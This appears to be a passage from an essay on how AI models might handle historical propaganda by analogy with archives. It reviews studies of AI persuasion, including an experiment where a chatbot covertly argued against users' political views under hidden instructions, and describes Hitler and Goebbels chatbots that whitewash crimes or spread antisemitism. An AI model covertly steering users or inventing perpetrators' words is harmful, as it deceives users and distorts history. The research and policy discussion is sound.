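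| Munich edition of *Mein Kampf* | How the text appears on the page | The institute's editors | Nothing | More than 3,500 notes | Sales figures and reviews |
| Jim Crow Museum | Children's visits and photography | The museum | Age, and credentials for photographs | Panels, guides and rebuttals | The founder's observations |
| Terrorist material | Viewing or possession | A website's founder, or a state censor | Institution or purpose | Often only a warning | Signs that jihadists used an open archive |
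| AI safety filters | The model's output | The AI company, and partly the developer | Scores for the text | None | Counts of harmless text blocked |
| Vintage models | The weights or a public chat | The developers | Usually nothing | Notices, such as Kocur's warning about antisemitic output | One experiment on users' view of the past |
| Company rules for chatbots | What the model writes | The AI company | The request and the conversation | Sometimes criticism inside the answer | Tests of whether models follow the rules |
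| Verified access | How much the model blocks | The AI company | Identity, institution or project | None | One test showing a small cost to ordinary users |

The evidence in every row is limited. Institutions have decades of experience, but nobody in these cases compared readers who were given an explanation with readers who weren't. AI researchers have counted thousands of refusals, but these counts measure how much a control hinders legitimate users, not how much harm it prevents.

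### The argument in premises

The argument for treating a model like an archive has three premises:

1. The same item can harm or inform, depending on the setting.
2. Controls on access and context reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
3. A model can apply equivalent controls.

If all three are true, an AI company should handle harmful historical material much as an archive does.

The claim that the effect of harmful material depends on its setting is mostly right. Streicher's subscribers read the same articles that the Nuremberg prosecutors used to convict him. But the claim fails for practical instructions such as bomb recipes, and it is only partly true of degrading pictures. One student sat stunned in front of the "Alligator Bait" picture even though an expert was in the room. A chatbot also has little influence over the setting, because a user can paste an answer written for a classroom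 into a group chat.

There is much less evidence that the controls reduce harm. Content warnings did not reduce distress in experiments, and a label alone doesn't seem to make people more sceptical either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read public policy messages labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points with either label, although most participants believed the labels. A label like this identifies the writer without explaining what is wrong with the message, so a historian's note might still work better.

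The more a control burdens readers, the better the evidence for it should be. A historian can read two sentences about who published an article in seconds, so weak evidence is enough to justify adding them. A passport check is a much greater burden, so an AI company should have better evidence that the check prevents harm.

A model can match some of an archive's controls and improve on one. At a screening of a restricted film, a single speaker addresses the whole audience, whereas a chatbot can explain *Jud Süß* to one 15-year-old and answer that pupil's questions at any hour. But a model has no equivalent of a reading room, and a company can't recall a translation once the user has copied it.

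The argument also has the unstated premise that the item already exists. All five institutional cases concern things that somebody else made. A model is in a similar position when it translates an old article, but not when it writes a new one.

### Old propaganda and new propaganda

An old newspaper has limits that nobody needs to enforce. *Der Stürmer* contains nothing about this week's news, and most of the people it attacked by name are dead. Its spelling, typeface and references show its age. But a user could ask a chatbot to rewrite the argument of one of its 1938 articles so that it is about Muslims in a particular town, with a mention of the mosque that opened there last month, and then request a version for each neighbouring town.

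Archives justify keeping propaganda mainly because it is historical evidence. New propaganda written by a model lacks that justification, because it is evidence only that someone asked for it.

Invented material can even damage genuine evidence. In *AI and the Holocaust*, a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, Makhortykh (2024) warns that models make it easy to fake survivors' testimonies or perpetrators' reflections that look convincing to non-experts. Models have also produced fakes by accident. ChatGPT invented a campaign of mass murder called the "Holocaust by drowning", and Google's Bard made up quotations from witnesses. Those chatbots are several generations old and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but deliberate forgery becomes easier as models improve.

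Makhortykh also describes the "liar's dividend", in which a Holocaust denier can dismiss a real recording as AI-generated because people know that convincing fakes exist. An archive can respond by producing the original and the record of where it came from. This gives archives a new reason to keep originals easy to consult, since restricted originals are less useful for exposing forgeries.

A sceptic could reply that hateful text was never scarce, because anyone can write a leaflet by hand or with an open-weight model. *Character Flaws*, a study by the network analysis company Graphika, gives this view some support. Graphika searched five platforms where users build their own chatbot characters. As of January 2025, it found no more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on any of them, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. The true number was probably higher, because the searches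 relied on keywords and some creators misspell names to avoid moderators. Even so, most people who could easily make such characters evidently made other kinds instead. A few determined users could still produce a lot of text, and the harm would depend on whether it reached and persuaded anyone.

### How persuasive is an AI?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three worked like this:

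1. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A website randomly paired them with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.
3. They exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes.
4. They rated the position again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

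The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters who had practised. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were false. This is the most worrying result for propaganda, because a propagandist doesn't need to be accurate.

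The AI also increased donations to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations.

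*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

In studies like these, researchers pay people to sit through an attempt to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then divided the voters at random into three groups for eight weeks:

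- One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. That is a change of about 1 percentage point compared with 21 in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

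One reason is that the hidden argument rarely came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give it more openings. But those who did see it also changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. A passing mention is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users in the hidden-argument group also rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

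Neither experiment tested historical propaganda. The participants discussed ordinary policies, and someone who changes their mind about a monthly payment might still be repelled by an article that compares their neighbours to germs. The AI in the British study could answer objections, which a newspaper article from 1938 can't. The teams also didn't test whether a historian's explanation protects readers. It would therefore be wrong to use the 4.6 or 21 points to estimate the harm of translating *Der Stürmer*.

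The results help show which requests call for the most caution. A model that ran a recruiter's account and answered each reader's doubts about hating a minority would be using the ability that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but a model translating an old article would not. Velez and colleagues note that existing research has found only modest effects from tailoring political messages to particular groups, so long conversations with many people are probably a bigger danger than hundreds of slightly different leaflets.

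### Chatbots that speak as perpetrators

A chatbot that plays Joseph Goebbels produces new propaganda as conversation, the format that worked best in these experiments. The app Historical Figures offered such a chatbot. It also charged users to talk to a Hitler chatbot, which Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* criticized. Makhortykh reports that the app wrongly presented Goebbels and others as having had no deliberate part in the Holocaust, and even as having tried to protect Jews.

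Other people have since built their own versions. Graphika found six Hitler characters across the five platforms and reports that such characters generally express views consistent with his ideology. It also found characters based on real mass shooters, most of them apparently made for erotic role-play.

Company rules have not reliably prevented this. Futurism reports that an NBC investigation found Hitler chatbots on Meta's platforms, although Meta had rules about which real people users' chatbots could imitate. Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, still hosted characters based on school shooters more than a year after Futurism first reported them.

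A Goebbels chatbot that denies his crimes and a Hitler chatbot that repeats his views fail in opposite ways. A model trained to be agreeable may give a mass murderer excuses or regrets that he never expressed, much as the Anne Frank chatbot avoided blaming anyone for her death. If a developer trains the model to be less agreeable, it gives pupils fluent antisemitism and answers their objections. In both cases, pupils may come away with quotations that the real person never said.

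Teachers still have good reasons to be interested in role-play. Klein (2023), in *Chatbots That Impersonate Famous Figures*, imagines a class questioning James Madison about drafting the US Constitution, but notes that many of these tools mix errors with facts. Pupils who have to think of questions may also pay more attention than those who read notes.

In a 2019 passage that Makhortykh quotes, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, a body of member governments, warned against role-play that encourages pupils to imagine they were directly involved in the Holocaust. It said that some pupils may become excited by the power and even the "glamour" of the Nazis, and that others may find the role-play intensely stressful because of their own or their family's history. Makhortykh similarly advises teachers to avoid virtual-reality simulations of a concentration camp.

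The alliance updated its advice in 2026. Its lead writer, Paula Cowan, explains in Tes' *How to teach about the Holocaust in the digital age* (2026) that teachers can use fiction if they add factual sources and clearly separate imagination from history. Cowan was writing about novels, and her advice would be difficult to follow with a chatbot that can combine a real event and an invented remark in one sentence.

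Role-play can cast the user as an investigator instead of a perpetrator. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) includes the instructions for a game set in Vienna in June 1936, in which the player is a time traveller from 2036 who has to find out why the philosopher Moritz Schlick was murdered. The model describes the city, plays the people in it and offers four possible actions after each turn. The instructions require it to stay as close as possible to the historical facts. Because players are investigating, they have a reason to doubt what the characters tell them. The dialogue is still invented, and a teacher would have to make that clear.

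A museum could also have software select real statements instead of writing new ones. In the USC Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony, visitors question a Holocaust survivor on a screen, and a program picks the best answer from interviews the survivor recorded. A similar program about a perpetrator such as Goebbels could respond only with dated extracts from his diaries and speeches, each with a historian's note.

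Some scholars would object even to this. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, a collection of short papers (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Victoria Richardson-Walden argues that simulated conversations give people a false impression of what AI is, and thinks AI is more useful for sorting and analysing large collections. A plain search tool for Goebbels's writings would meet this objection and still let pupils search the sources for answers to their own questions.

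### Four requests about old material

The historian who wants the 1938 *Stürmer* article in English could get the German original by signing a form at a library like Würzburg's, or without conditions from an open American collection. A model should translate the whole article and put the date, the publisher and Streicher's conviction in a separate note that the historian can delete. A credential shouldn't change the answer, because the text is already public. But if the historian then asks the model to remove the dates and replace Jews with a present-day minority, the model should treat this as a request for new propaganda.

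Another user has found *Jud Süß* online and asks how it works as propaganda. A German cinema would provide a speaker to explain the film, and a model can do much of that job. The main risk is a vague answer. Todd Presner's research group, writing in the same collection as Richardson-Walden, uses the term "Holocaust vibe" for AI answers that sound right but rely on stock phrases and tidy moral lessons. A better answer would explain what the film changed about Joseph Süß Oppenheimer's life and how its ending justifies expelling Jews, and anyone should be able to get that explanation without a credential.

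Someone writing an essay may ask for the passage in *Mein Kampf* about poison gas. The Munich institute provides it free online with the editors' note, so asking for a credential would add nothing. A model should quote the passage, identify the volume and chapter, and add that historians do not read it as a plan that already existed in the 1920s. Accuracy matters more than who is asking, since a chatbot could misquote Hitler as Bard misquoted witnesses. If the model can search the web, it should copy the words from the edition and link to the page. If the user wants a whole chapter, the link is more useful than a long quotation.

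The Christchurch attacker's manifesto is different because some violent people treat it as an example to follow. In New Zealand, a researcher needs the chief censor's permission to have a copy. A chatbot should give anyone a summary of the main claims, where they came from and what the attacker did, without including tactical advice or the slogans he wanted people to repeat. A credential should matter if a researcher needs a full translation, including the practical passages. A researcher in New Zealand would then need both the company's approval and the censor's.

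### Three requests for new material

Suppose a teacher asks for a Goebbels speech for a school play. An archive could supply a real speech but wouldn't write one. A model could select short extracts from real speeches and build a scene around them, with one listener who objects and another who joins in the applause. If the play needs invented lines, the model should tie them to a particular event in the 1930s and mark them as invented in the script. It should decline to write a complete, rousing speech that would work equally well at a rally today, even if the user proves they are a teacher, because the speech would be just as easy to misuse. A school's own chatbot could still handle the request better than a general one, because the school can tell the model the pupils' ages and what they have already studied.

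A user might ask for a new leaflet, in the style of the 1930s, against a minority in their own town. An archive can only supply old leaflets, but a model could write the new one. The model should decline, and offer to analyse an old leaflet or explain how its techniques reappear in current propaganda. The people the new leaflet attacks are alive and could find it in their letterboxes, so the old style doesn't make the request historical. A professor's credential shouldn't change this, because studying how such leaflets work doesn't require a finished one about real people.

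Some companies have been less strict. *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta's internal guidelines listed a statement that Black people are "dumber than White people" as an acceptable output. Before Meta changed this policy, a user could have copied such an answer straight into a leaflet.

The last request is for 500 of these leaflets to train software that detects them. An archive could offer copies of the old ones, perhaps under an agreement about storage and use. These would help, but a detector trained only on 1930s leaflets might miss current slang and targets. Posts from extremist forums, which some researchers already share with verified colleagues, would fill part of the gap. If the team still needs new examples, a model should write them only for researchers with verified access.

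Even then, the company could reduce the danger by having the model write typical leaflets instead of the most persuasive ones it can. A detector mainly has to recognise what extremists usually write, and typical leaflets would be less useful to a recruiter if they leaked.
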